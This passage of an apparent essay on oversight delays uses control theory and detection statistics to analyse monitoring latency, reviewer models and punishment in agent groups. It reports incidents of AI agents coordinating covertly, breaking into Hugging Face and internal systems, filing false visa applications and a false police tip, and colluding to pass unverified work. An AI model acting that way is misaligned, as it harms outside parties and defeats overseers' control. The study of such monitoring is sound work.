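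Two results from the same model are reasons for caution about using such a window. Past a critical delay between 8 and 9 seconds, the grid was always unstable, even with the averaging described below. At certain delays, such as 1.4 seconds, a disturbance could fade quickly and then escalate much later. Schäfer and colleagues had to simulate 1,500 seconds of operation to catch such cases, which a short trial would have missed because the first few swings shrink.

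Scholl and colleagues show that behavior within the unstable ranges of delay can also be complicated. They studied a pendulum-like equation for a single generator, in which the restoring force weakens at large angles. As they increased the delay, regular cycles of limited size appeared repeatedly, and some gave way to more irregular motion.

### Example two: stability that needs the delay

Suppose the price agent's traffic does not drift back to target but slightly overreacts to its own movements, so that its swings grow without any overseer. The loop is then

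x″ − 0.1x′ + x + 0.2x(t−τ) = 0

An overseer who reacts immediately to the surplus cannot stabilise it at any gain, because the correction changes only the stiffness and leaves the damping negative.

The crossings occur at the same two frequencies as before, but sin(ωτ) is now −ω/2. The slow swing can persist at delays of 3.98 and 10.92 hours, and the fast one at 5.28 and 11.10 hours. This loop is unstable at delays shorter than 3.98 hours, stable between 3.98 and 5.28 hours, and then unstable again until 10.92 hours. It is stable once more between 10.92 and 11.10 hours, and unstable at all longer delays.

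The first-order formula puts the main window between 3.67 and 5.76 hours, which is 60% too wide. It treats the length of the cycle as fixed, but the correction changes the stiffness, which changes the length of the cycle. A delay of 5.5 hours falls inside that window but would produce growing swings.

This loop also needs a minimum delay to stay stable. At a delay of 4.5 hours, it becomes unstable if the delay grows by more than 0.78 hours, which is the usual delay margin, or if the overseer gets more than 0.52 hours faster.

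Atay (1997), in *Stability, Feedback, and Delays*, proves a theorem for oscillations with no damping, which neither grow nor shrink by themselves. Some delayed correction of the position makes them die out unless the delay is a whole number of half cycles (ωτ is a multiple of π). The correction must not be too strong. For the price agent's rhythm and a delay of 4.5 hours, Atay's stability boundaries limit the gain to about 0.51. The highest possible gain is 0.6 in the window of delays that includes 4.5 hours, and 0.28 in the next window that suits the same kind of correction.

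The right direction for the push also depends on the delay. When the delay is less than half a cycle, the correction that calms the oscillation pushes in the same direction as the old error, which would look wrong to an overseer who thought only about the target. *Stability Tests for Second Order Linear and Nonlinear Delayed Models* (2014) gives an example of this kind, x″ = −49x + 7x(t−1), which would swing forever without the delay, but with it the swings die out. The paper contrasts this example with first-order linear equations, where delay mostly destabilises or changes nothing.

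Atay's 2007 paper applies the same method to the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a system that never comes to rest because it amplifies small swings and damps large ones. Immediate feedback on position cannot stop the oscillation. In simulations, feedback with a delay of 1 time unit, about a sixth of a cycle, stopped it at both gains tested.

### Comparing a system with its own past

In a different use of delay, the controller reacts at once but compares the present reading with an old one. Pyragas (1992), in *Continuous control of chaos by self-controlling feedback*, proposed a correction of the form

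K·[y(t−τ) − y(t)]

where y is the measured output and K is the gain. He wanted to make chaotic systems follow a regular cycle. Such systems contain many cycles that they could follow but always drift away from. If τ equals the period of one of these cycles, the correction vanishes while the system is on it and pulls the system back when it drifts. The method needs no model of the system and no reference signal, only a record of its recent past. In simulations of a chaotic system called the Rössler system, delays of 5.9 and 11.75 time units stabilised cycles with those periods. When the delay was far from any period, the output could stay chaotic or settle into a cycle that the original system did not have. Pyragas also found that the gain had to lie in a much narrower range than when he supplied the target cycle from outside.

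Hövel and Schöll, in *Control of unstable steady states by time-delayed feedback methods*, used the same correction to hold a system at rest. Without it, the system spirals outward with a period of 2 time units. The correction worked best with the reading from half a period earlier, when the system was on the opposite side of the target, because that reading differs most from the current one. Using the reading from a whole period earlier failed at any gain, because the two readings hardly differ.

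They then added a latency between measurement and correction, which corresponds to an overseer's reaction delay. At a gain of 0.3, a latency of 0.1 shrank the range of workable comparison delays, and a latency of 0.3, only 15% of the period, eliminated it. In this method, stability comes from keeping old readings, and acting on them slowly still does harm. For an AI overseer, this supports keeping good logs but does not justify slow review.

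Self-comparison can also let a system settle on the wrong behaviour, because the correction is zero whenever the system stops changing. If the price agent settled at 300 requests an hour, an overseer who only compared today's traffic with yesterday's would leave it there.

### Spreading and switching delays

All these results assume a single, constant delay, but real reaction delays vary, and the variation often helps stability. With a spread of delays, each correction blends readings of different ages, as an average over past traffic would. Bernard (2009) proves that a first-order linear loop with such a spread is stable whenever it would be stable with a single delay equal to the mean.

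For systems with a rhythm the effect can go either way. Atay's 2007 paper shows that a small spread around the mean weakens the effect of a delay, whether that effect is good or bad. If the delays are spread evenly from μ below the mean to μ above it, with μ in radians of the cycle, the change in damping shrinks by the factor

sin(μ)/μ

Averaging can stabilize a loop or destabilize it, as the two worked examples show. In example one, the loop is unstable with a delay of exactly 2 hours, but stable if the overseer responds to the average surplus over the last 4 hours, which also has a mean age of 2 hours. In example two, the loop is stable with a delay of 4.5 hours, but unstable with an average of readings between 2.5 and 6.5 hours old. Averaging weakens the delay's effect, which helps the first loop because the delay destabilizes it, and harms the second because it needs the delay to stay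 stable.

When the spread covers a whole cycle, μ equals π and the factor is zero. This probably explains much of Schäfer and colleagues' success with averaging. When customers in their model responded to the grid's average frequency over 2 seconds, about one natural period, the unstable ranges of delay below 7 seconds disappeared. Most of the damping then came from the grid itself, because the averaged response added or removed little.

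Random switching between delays can act like a spread of delays if the switching is fast enough. *Stochastic switching of delayed feedback suppresses oscillations in genetic regulatory systems* (Karamched and Miles, 2023) models a protein that slows its own production after a delay. The delay jumps at random between two values, each of which would cause lasting oscillations on its own. With slow switching, the protein level alternates between two kinds of oscillation, but it settles down when switching is fast because the system in effect responds to both delays at once.

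The benefit of varying the delay can be small. In *Delay Switching across the Stability Boundary*, Ohira simulated the first-order loop of the previous section with a gain of 1.5, which is stable only for constant delays below 1.047. A constant delay of 1.05 was unstable, but alternating between 0.92 and 1.18 at every time step was stable. If such fast alternation acts as an even mix of the two delays, it raises the limit on the average delay to about 1.067, an improvement of 2%. Ohira simulated a version of the equation that moves in small steps, and he warns that the continuous equation might behave differently.

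Engineers have also varied delays on purpose. *Stabilization of unstable steady states by variable delay feedback control* (2008) studied Pyragas's method and found that a continually changing delay worked over a much larger range of gains and delays than a fixed one. *Delayed feedback control of unstable steady states with high-frequency modulation* (2013) found the same advantage when the control loop had a small latency, and reported success in cases where a constant delay always fails.

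This does not justify erratic human review, because the delays in these studies vary quickly compared with the system's own movements. If a review team takes two hours in a quiet week and two days in a busy one, its delay changes slowly, so the loop has to be stable in each week by itself. Cooper and Fischer's advice to correct more cautiously when lags are unpredictable still applies, since a stable loop can fluctuate a great deal.

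### Loops without a rhythm

Yan and Shi (2015), in *Stability Switches in a Logistic Population Model*, explain why the first-order loop of the previous section has no second window of stability. They use a population model that reduces to the same equation near its resting state. That equation has only one frequency at which a swing can persist, so it has no slow boundary at which stability could return. At each of its boundaries at longer delays, another oscillation starts to grow and none stops.

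Windows do become possible if a first-order loop contains a second delayed correction. Yan and Shi analyse a population that responds to its present size, its size τ ago and its size 2τ ago. Their conditions allow, for example, the loop

dx/dt = −x − x(t−τ) − 0.9x(t−2τ)

which is stable for delays below 2.25, unstable from there to 9.43, stable again up to 10.53 and unstable beyond. An AI system with two layers of review, the second twice as slow as the first, could in principle have this structure. *Analysis of Chaos and Bifurcation in Nonlinear two-delay differential equation* (2026) reports the same sequence of stable, unstable and stable again in another equation with two delays. In Yan and Shi's model such windows exist only for certain combinations of strengths, and the one in the example covers a narrow range of long delays. A designer would hardly aim for it, but might run into the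 unstable stretch before it.

### What an oversight loop would need

A longer delay could calm an AI system in this way only if the system already tended to overshoot and return when nobody was correcting it, as the price agent does when traffic and staleness each respond to changes in the other. A daily pattern imposed by customers does not meet this condition, because the customers would keep driving it however much damping the overseer added.

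The rhythm would also have to be steady, and the overseer would have to know both its period and the whole reaction delay. Atay says that using the method in large social and economic systems would likewise require reliable estimates of both. If example two had a 24-hour cycle, with everything else scaled to match, the reaction delay would have to stay between about 15 and 20 hours. A human review process that sometimes finished in 10 hours and sometimes took 24 would fall outside that range in both cases.

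Software and models change often, so a steady rhythm is harder to rely on. A system may also have several rhythms at once, and a delay that calms one can strengthen another. To first order, a correction like the price agent's with a 4.5-hour delay adds damping to swings with periods between 4.5 and 9 hours. It removes damping from swings with periods longer than 9 hours, including a 12-hour one, and from those with periods between 3 and 4.5 hours.

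Even where these conditions hold, waiting is rarely the best way to add damping. An overseer with fresh data can respond to the trend directly. In example two, a prompt correction proportional to x′ stabilises the loop as soon as its gain exceeds 0.1, and it doesn't need careful timing. Where the data are too noisy for that, comparing the current reading with an older one may work better. A deliberately slow reaction makes sense mainly when the overseer can only get old data and knows the oscillation's period well.

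Speeding up a slow overseer can make the loop unstable. If the company in example one invests in faster review and cuts the overseer's delay from 4.5 hours to 1.5 hours, the loop moves from its calmest range into an unstable one. The engineers would do better to cut the delay further, to below half an hour, or to halve the gain to just under 0.1 while the delay is in between, than to conclude that faster oversight was a mistake. Experiments with cooperating language model agents have also found moderate delays to be worst, but this pattern alone does not show that a rhythm is the cause. To test for one, engineers could switch the correction off in a safe environment and see whether the swings continue at nearly the same period.

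## Monitoring latency and growing problems

Some errors grow if nobody corrects them, unlike the errors in most of the loops so far, which stayed the same size, faded or swung back. Suppose a scheduler gives the price agent more computing time whenever it has collected more pages than planned, and less whenever it has collected fewer. A surplus then brings more computing time, which makes the surplus larger, and a shortfall grows in the same way. If nobody steps in, any deviation from 100 requests an hour doubles every 10 minutes.

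With an overseer who corrects in proportion to an old reading, the surplus x follows

dx/dt = r·x − k·x(t−τ)

where r is the growth rate, k the gain and τ the reaction delay, which includes the monitoring latency. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by r, so a doubling time of 10 minutes means a growth rate of 0.069 per minute.

### How long continuous correction can wait

Without delay, any gain above r shrinks the surplus. To find the effect of a delay, write x as e^(rt)·y, which separates out the growth that would happen anyway. The remaining factor y follows

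dy/dt = −k·e^(−rτ)·y(t−τ)

This is the earlier no-growth loop with a weaker gain. By Michiels' result, the fastest long-run decay in that loop is 1/τ. Growth subtracts r from that rate, so the surplus can shrink at a rate of at most 1/τ − r. This is positive only if rτ is below 1, so no gain can make the surplus shrink if the delay is 1.44 doubling times or longer. For the price agent, that limit is 14.4 minutes, the time in which an uncorrected surplus grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

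Below the limit, the gain still has to fall within a range. If it is lower than r, the overseer removes less than the growth adds. If it is too high, the surplus swings to either side of the target and the swings grow. Trying a steady wave, x = e^(iωt), gives two conditions for the upper limit:

k·cos(ωτ) = r

k·sin(ωτ) = ω

With a 10-minute delay, the gain must be between 0.069 and 0.116 per minute. This range narrows quickly as the delay approaches the limit.

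| Reaction delay (minutes) | Gains that hold the surplus (per minute) | Growth during the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.069 to 0.74 | 1.15 times |
| 5 | 0.069 to 0.27 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 0.069 to 0.116 | 2 times |
| 13 | 0.069 to 0.081 | 2.5 times |
| 15 | None | 2.8 times |
| 30 | None | 8 times |

Recovery is slow even with the best gain, which is 0.074 per minute at a delay of 10 minutes. With that gain and delay, a surplus that starts at 10 requests an hour climbs to about 27 after half an hour and is still at 20 after an hour. In the long run, it halves every 23 minutes.

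The best gain is also only 6% above the lower limit. An overseer who underestimates the growth rate by 10% and calculates the best gain from that estimate would choose 0.0687, which is slightly too weak, so the surplus would keep growing slowly. A somewhat higher gain is safer but causes some overshoot.

The rule that a cycle lasts about four delays fails for growing problems. At the upper limit for a 10-minute delay, one cycle takes 68 minutes, so an engineer who divided by four would look for a 17-minute delay instead. The closer the delay comes to 14.4 minutes, the longer the cycle becomes relative to the delay.

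### Stopping the problem once

The limit on the delay assumes that overcorrection creates a new problem, as it does when a shortfall grows the same way a surplus does. But many problems grow in only one direction. Suppose a faulty instruction spreads among many copies of the price agent, and the number of affected copies doubles every 10 minutes. Once that number reaches zero, the instruction can't spread any further.

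An overseer who can halt every affected copy at once needs only a single correction, so there is no loop to destabilise. The delay then determines only how large the problem gets, which is its initial size times

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

After 30 minutes the problem is eight times as large. A 30-minute delay is more than twice the longest that continuous correction could tolerate, but the stop still works.

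A gradual clean-up can also work at this delay if it is strong enough. Suppose that each minute the overseer repairs 20% of the number of copies that were affected 30 minutes earlier. Ten affected copies grow to 80 before the first repair. The number peaks at about 170 after 56 minutes and reaches zero after 72. If the overseer repairs less than about 9.8% per minute, it never catches up.

A stop that misses some copies only delays the problem. If the problem doubles every 10 minutes and 1% of the copies keep running, it is back to its old size after 6.6 doublings, or 66 minutes. Delaying the stop by 10 minutes can therefore be worthwhile, even though the problem doubles once more, if that is enough time to find the last copies. Another option is to slow the agents, which lengthens the doubling time and leaves more time to react.

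How much a problem grows can also depend on how many steps the agent takes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a long control lag lets failures cascade, because the model keeps acting on a corrupted state until the correction arrives. If each step made the error 10% larger, a lag of seven steps would roughly double it.

### What prediction can recover

An overseer who knows the growth rate and remembers its own corrections can estimate the present surplus from an old reading. It multiplies the reading by the growth since then and subtracts the effect of every correction made in the meantime:

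x(t) = e^(rτ)·x(t−τ) − ∫ e^(r(t−s))·u(s) ds

The integral runs from t−τ to t, and u(s) is the rate of correction at time s. People who know their shower do something similar when they take their last turn of the tap into account before turning it again.

If the estimate is exact, the loop behaves as if it had no delay once the first reading arrives, and the limit on rτ disappears. With a 10-minute delay, the overseer could use a gain of 0.139 per minute, which would cause growing swings without prediction. A surplus of 10 would double to 20 before the first correction, then halve every 10 minutes, reaching 5 after half an hour. Without prediction, even the best gain would leave a surplus of 27 at that point.

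Prediction can't undo growth before the first reading arrives, and it magnifies errors in the readings. If a reading is off by one request, the estimate is off by e^(rτ) requests, which is 2 for a delay of 10 minutes and 8 for 30. With readings that are typically off by 10 requests an hour, an estimate across a 30-minute delay would be off by about 80, nearly as much as the target itself.

No linear controller avoids this. If it keeps the loop stable, measurement errors of some frequency reappear in the surplus at least e^(rτ) times as large. By the same bound, some relative error of e^(−rτ) or less in the overseer's model of the agent is enough to destabilise the loop. The value of e^(−rτ) is one half at a delay of 10 minutes and one eighth at 30.

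The growth rate is usually uncertain. If the surplus doubles every 9 minutes and the overseer assumes 10, its estimate of the surplus after 30 minutes will be about a fifth too low. The overseer therefore needs prediction most when the delay is long compared with the doubling time, but prediction is also least reliable then.

### Why a monitor may gain by waiting

All this assumes that the overseer knows there is a problem. But readings fluctuate, and a monitor that raises an alarm at every unusual reading will mostly raise false alarms. Quickest-change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change as early as possible for a given rate of false alarms. Its standard method is the cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

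Suppose the monitor takes one traffic reading a minute. Normal readings scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a fault would move their average to 110. The monitor gives each reading a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is with the fault than without it. For bell-shaped readings the score works out as

(reading − 105) ÷ 10

The monitor adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Readings of 108, 95, 115, 112 and 107 score 0.3, −1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, so the total goes from 0.3 to 0 and then to 1.0, 1.7 and 1.9.

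Without a fault, the average score is −0.5, so the total keeps falling back to zero. With the fault, the average score is +0.5. This second average is D, the evidence per observation, and the total takes about h/D observations to reach the threshold h. False alarms occur on average at most once every e^h observations. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms have to be very rare, no method has a substantially shorter worst-case delay.

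For one false alarm per 100 observations, h is 4.6 and detection takes about 9 observations. For one per 1,000, h is 6.9 and detection takes about 14. These estimates are conservative, and a closer approximation for normally distributed readings gives about 6 and 10 observations instead. By either method, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only four or five observations.

Accepting slower detection to reduce false alarms is often worthwhile. If every false alarm halts the agent for an hour, reducing false alarms from one per 100 minutes of operation to one per 1,000 cuts the share of time the agent is idle from more than a third to about 6%, but lets a real fault run for about five minutes longer.

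When the problem grows, those five minutes cost more. With A observations between false alarms, on average, and r measured per observation, the problem grows before the alarm by a factor of about

A^(r/D)

If the problem doubles every 10 minutes, this factor is 1.9 when false alarms occur once per 100 minutes and 2.6 when they occur once per 1,000. To see when waiting reduces total damage, suppose a real problem begins about once a week (every 10,000 minutes) and would do as much damage as ten false alarms if the overseer stopped it immediately. The table gives the total weekly damage, with one false alarm as the unit.

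| Minutes between false alarms | Detection delay (minutes) | Weekly cost if the problem doubles every 10 minutes | Weekly cost if it doubles every 2 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 1,014 | 1,049 |
| 100 | 9 | 119 | 343 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 36 | 1,211 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 37 | 5,925 |

For the slower-growing problem, waiting 14 minutes instead of 9 reduces the loss by about 70%, and the exact threshold hardly matters after that. For the faster-growing one, the same extra wait more than triples the loss. The table somewhat overstates the loss from waiting, because a problem also becomes easier to detect as it grows. When the shift in the readings doubles, each observation provides four times as much evidence.

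The wait for an alarm may also not be part of the delay that destabilises a loop. After the alarm, the overseer can make corrections using each new reading, and only the remaining parts of the reaction delay count toward the 14.4-minute limit. An overseer who needs a fresh alarm before every correction must wait out the statistical delay each time.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to follow a quick, sensitive check with a slower, more careful one, as Anthropic did in its wider transcript search. That search found the four incidents the company already knew about, which works out to more than two million first-stage flags per incident. The earlier search, which missed one of the four, relied on an AI agent partly because the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

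### Seconds for a reviewer model

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can take seconds to do so. In *Reinforced Agent*, where a second model reviewed tool calls, times varied widely around the average. The reviewer raised the median time per item from 0.79 to 4.44 seconds and the 95th percentile from 3.53 to 22.1 seconds. On the longer tasks, the median rose from 116 to 259 seconds and the 95th percentile from 469 to 988. The reviewer added an average of between five and six seconds per turn on these tasks.

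A problem that doubles every 10 minutes grows by less than 1% during a few extra seconds of delay. A designer who needs a guaranteed response time should still plan for the slow cases, because one item in twenty takes almost three times the average or longer.

The reviewer in these timing tests was GPT-4o, with up to five rounds of feedback. In a separate test, GPT-4o with its first set of instructions corrected 30.2% of the agent's errors but turned 14.2% of the agent's correct answers into wrong ones. The best reviewer, the reasoning model o3-mini with better instructions, corrected 36.8% of errors and made 11.7% of correct answers wrong. At o3-mini's rates, a reviewer improves accuracy only if the agent is wrong more than about 24% of the time.

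These error rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The agent alone chose and used tools correctly in 90.9% of cases. At these rates, o3-mini should have lowered that accuracy to about 84%, but the paper reports a rise to 91.8%. The error rates may come from a different mix of cases, and they are a poor basis for predicting how well a reviewer would do elsewhere.

In 23% of cases, GPT-4o asked for needless extra rounds, a kind of false alarm, because it expected results from calls that had not yet run. Adding one instruction cut this to 8%. A change like that makes the monitor better at telling good calls from bad ones, which raises D in the cumulative sum. Raising h also reduces false alarms, but it slows detection.

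### Days and months in the incidents of 2026

The best-documented case of a growing problem ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately in a cybersecurity test, but they began exchanging messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the first message on their main message board to the evening of July 8. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 were taking part in the attack, and by the end of July 13, about 1,200 had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

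If "a few hours" means four, the number of agents at first doubled about every 43 minutes, and an overseer correcting continuously would have had to react within about an hour. Growth then slowed to roughly one doubling a day. Part of this slower growth was not self-driven, because OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. No single growth rate fits the whole episode well, and extrapolating from the first evening would have greatly overestimated the later numbers.

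For a single stop, the interval between the first message and the attack matters more. It was about two and a half days, so a complete stop within two days of the first message would have come before the attack. According to its technical report, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, 11 days after it began, and took the first steps to contain it on July 20. By then the message board had been much quieter for about a week. Hugging Face, the target, reacted faster and ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting.

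OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of unauthorized internet access. On June 26, agents in another run of the same test compromised an internal system. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A second alert followed on July 5, and OpenAI took the system offline that day.

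The monitoring latency in that episode was one day, and the reaction delay was nine. Faster monitoring could have saved at most one day, while a different decision on June 27 could have saved eight. The eventual stop was also incomplete. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that its product guardrails, which were switched off for these tests, would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

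Anthropic's latencies were longer, but the problems grew less. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of the company's test models submitted a visa application on the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on October 8. The department had processed none of the applications. If all 20 had the same cause, finding and fixing it within two months of the first application would have prevented the other 19.

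The problem caused by the false homicide tip of July 18 did not grow. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Little would probably have changed if the police had heard of it after 8 days instead of 81. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have started a chain of wasted or harmful work, and the delay would have mattered much more.

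| Incident | Began | Discovered by the company | Monitoring latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, compromised internal system | June 26 | June 27 | 1 day |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 8 | July 19 | 11 days |
| Anthropic, visa applications in August | August | Late September | 1 to 2 months |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July 18 | Late September | Over 2 months |
| Anthropic, visa application in May | May | Late September | 4 to 5 months |
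| Anthropic, unauthorised access in a cybersecurity test | January | August | About 7 months |

When someone else has to repair the damage, finding the problem is only part of correcting it. Anthropic told the police and the State Department one to two weeks after finding the problems. Curi and colleagues quote a White House demand that AI companies disclose incidents "immediately", but officials did not explain how they would enforce this demand.

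These six figures do not give a typical monitoring latency. They come from incidents serious or embarrassing enough to publish, mostly in tests that ran without the usual safeguards. Fast catches are underrepresented, because a live monitor that blocks an action in seconds rarely makes the news. Incidents that nobody has found yet bias the figures toward shorter latencies, because they have no latency to report. Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts, so their latencies mainly reflect when the company decided to look.

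## Late punishment and late verification in groups of AI agents

Delay can also destabilize oversight when the agents adjust to the overseer. Suppose many companies run price-checking agents on one platform, which limits how fast each agent may open pages. An agent that ignores the limit gets fresher prices, so it gains by breaking the rule unless the platform punishes it. If agents break the rule whenever enforcement looks weak, and the platform cracks down whenever its figures look bad, out-of-date figures can keep both rule-breaking and enforcement rising and falling.

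### Punishment on an old alarm

Itkin models such a population with a replicator equation, the standard description in evolutionary game theory of how more profitable behaviour spreads. If x is the share of agents that break the rule, then

dx/dt = x(1−x)·[a − C·p(x(t−τ))]

Here a is what an agent gains by breaking the rule, and C is what it loses when punished. The probability of punishment, p, depends on what the share of rule-breakers, x, was τ time units ago. Rule-breaking spreads while the gain exceeds the expected punishment C·p, and declines otherwise. The factor x(1−x) makes the share change slowly when nearly all agents behave alike.

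The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve,

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x−c)))

where c is the share of rule-breakers at which the overseer punishes half the time. The sharpness s determines how abruptly the overseer switches from tolerance to punishment around that share.

The share of agents breaking the rule stops changing at x*, where the gain from breaking it equals the expected punishment, so p(x*) = a/C. In Itkin's example, a is 2, C is 7, s is 10 and c is 0.72. At x*, the overseer punishes 2/7 of the time, or about 29%, and 63% of the agents break the rule. This is a poor outcome for the overseer, but it is stable without delay.

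Near x*, a small deviation follows the first-order delayed equation from earlier, with a gain of C·x*(1−x*)·p′(x*), where p′ is the slope of the curve. Since that loop becomes unstable when gain times delay exceeds π/2, the critical delay is

τ_c = π/(2C·x*(1−x*)·p′(x*))

The slope in the example is 2.04 and the gain 3.34, which gives a critical delay of about 0.47 time units.

Sharper punishment lowers this limit because the slope at x* equals s·(a/C)·(1−a/C), which is proportional to s. A sharper overseer responds more strongly to the same small change in rule-breaking. With a sharpness of 20, the critical delay falls to 0.25, and with a sharpness of 5 it rises to 0.88. In this example, the gentler curve also leaves fewer rule-breakers at rest, 54%, because the overseer already punishes some of the time well below the threshold. (If the gain were more than half the penalty, a gentler curve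 would leave more of them.)

A heavier penalty has a smaller effect on stability. Doubling the penalty C to 14 lowers the critical delay only to 0.37, partly because the overseer then has to punish just one time in seven to make rule-breaking unprofitable.

### Reactive agents and learning agents

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities for 500 steps. At each step, each agent acts loyally, moderately or radically, and radical behaviour brings the highest reward if no punishment follows. The overseer computes an alarm level by averaging the agents' activity, giving more weight to more visible agents. The probability that it punishes depends on an earlier value of the alarm level.

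The simulation compares three kinds of agent. Fixed agents choose with constant probabilities and are radical 8% of the time. Reactive agents apply a threshold rule to the old alarm, their neighbours' behaviour and any punishment they have just received, and keep no memory of earlier steps. Learning agents use Q-learning, in which each agent keeps and updates a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The table below gives the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls runaway.

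| Delay (steps) | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" if the share of radical agents exceeds 40% at any time in its second half. This does not imply unlimited growth, and in the runaway runs the average share over that half was never above 30%. The rates depend on the cut-off. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, 100% of runs would count as runaway with a cut-off of 30%, and 64% with a cut-off of 50%.

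The reactive agents became unstable abruptly, with 90% of runs stable at a delay of two steps and 62% running away at three. When the alarm is low, these agents turn radical together. The punishment arrives some steps later, they retreat together, and the alarm falls again. Itkin concludes that reacting to old signals makes agents vulnerable to delay, and that learning partly protects them because an agent that remembers past punishment does not exploit every period of low alarm.

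I think the first half of this conclusion is sounder than the second. Fixed agents are immune to the instability only because punishment does not influence them, which also means their overseer cannot control them. This supports the claim that delay destabilizes only agents that react. The comparison between reactive and learning agents is harder to interpret because they differ in more than memory. The reactive agents follow a threshold rule, and all-or-nothing responses oscillate easily with or without memory. The learning agents also pick an action at random 8% of the time, which helps keep them from acting in sync. To isolate the effect of memory, Itkin would have to add agents that respond gradually but remember nothing.

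Without delay, all runs with reactive agents were stable, compared with about 42% of runs with learning agents, so the learning agents were not more stable in every condition.

Other runs agree qualitatively with the equation. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runs that ran away rose from 16% at a sharpness of 3 to 64% at a sharpness of 40, with much of the rise between 7 and 10. A denser network produced the same ranking of the three kinds of agent, although 27% of its reactive runs ran away even without delay. The runs cannot confirm the formula quantitatively, because a simulation step does not correspond to any particular amount of time in the equation.

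Itkin also let the overseer learn how hard to punish, using the same outdated information. Runaway fell from 32% of runs to 20%, but milder oscillation rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs per condition, the fall in runaway could be due to chance.

### Do language models react to punishment?

Real language model agents may react to punishment much less than these toy agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied a simulated town whose agents all ran on the model Grok, and found that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agent that received them. The median time from a sanction to that agent's next crime was one game hour. Most of this evidence concerns a single agent, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions and had instructions to stir up conflict.

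In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested penalties on pairs of agents that had fallen into accepting each other's work without the required evidence. An unexplained penalty of 10 points for each such acceptance had no significant effect. The pairs colluded in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes with the three models tested, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without the penalty. A message that named the violation cut collusion to 19% with GPT-6-Luna but only to 82% and 86% with the other two.

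Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion with every model. Memory therefore preserved rule-breaking in Cahyono's experiment, but seemed to restrain it in Itkin's simulation. The two results are compatible if memory mainly makes agents slow to change what they were already doing. Neither Cahyono nor Hyland-Wood and colleagues varied the delay of punishment, so their results cannot identify a critical delay. They do suggest that an overseer should check whether punishment changes the agents' behaviour at all before worrying about whether it comes late.

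### Populations that delay does not destabilise

Delay need not cause oscillation, even among agents that do respond to payoffs. Alboszta and Miękisz compared two models in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*. In both models, each of two strategies does better when it is rare, so the population's equilibrium is a mixture of the two.

In their "social" model, players imitate the strategy that had the higher average payoff some time ago. The mixture of strategies is stable only when the delay is short. Tao and Wang had already found the critical delay for the continuous version in 1997. It equals π/2 divided by the gain, as in Itkin's formula.

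In their "biological" model, players never switch strategies. New players are born some time after their parents played, in numbers that depend on the parents' payoffs. In this model, the mixture is stable at any delay.

The two cases differ because, under imitation, an old payoff difference keeps pushing the population in one direction, however far the population has moved since. Under delayed birth, the old population produces newcomers whose mix of strategies is closer to the resting state than its own was, and never on the far side of it. The population moves toward the newcomers' mix. It can cross the resting state, but it never ends up farther from it than it recently was.

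A platform would resemble the biological model if its agents never changed their behaviour and the platform replaced a constant share of them each week with copies of agents that did well a month earlier. The agents in Itkin's model behave more like imitators. The instability in his model therefore depends on agents changing their behaviour during their lifetime, which only some AI agents do.

Itkin acknowledges that the effect of delay depends on the model. He cites a 2012 work by Iijima in which a mixed population stays stable whatever the delay, and a 2023 model by Wettergren in which stability disappears and returns as the delay grows, because costs and benefits arrive with different delays. In *Evolutionary games with two species and delayed reciprocity*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) find that a delay in interactions between the two species changes only how long the population takes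 to settle, but a delay within a species can make it oscillate.

Delay can also change where a system settles. *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (Miękisz and Bodnar, 2021) extends the biological model by giving each strategy its own delay. In one of its games, 75% of players cooperate when the delays are equal. If cooperators' offspring take twice as long to appear as defectors', that share falls toward 37% as both delays grow. If defectors' offspring take longer, the share rises until everyone cooperates. An overseer who looked only for oscillation would miss a shift like this.

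### Verification in rounds

Late verification raises the same problem as late punishment, except that it corrects what agents believe. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a group of agents discussing a claim in rounds. Each agent holds a numerical belief, and the model tracks the error in that belief. In every round, the agents move toward their neighbours' beliefs, and some of these neighbours always hold the true value. A verifier also pushes each belief back toward the truth, but based on the error from δ (delta) rounds earlier.

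Itkin shows that the errors in such a network split into independent patterns. Leaving aside any constant source of new errors, each pattern follows the stepwise equation

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − β·x(t−δ)

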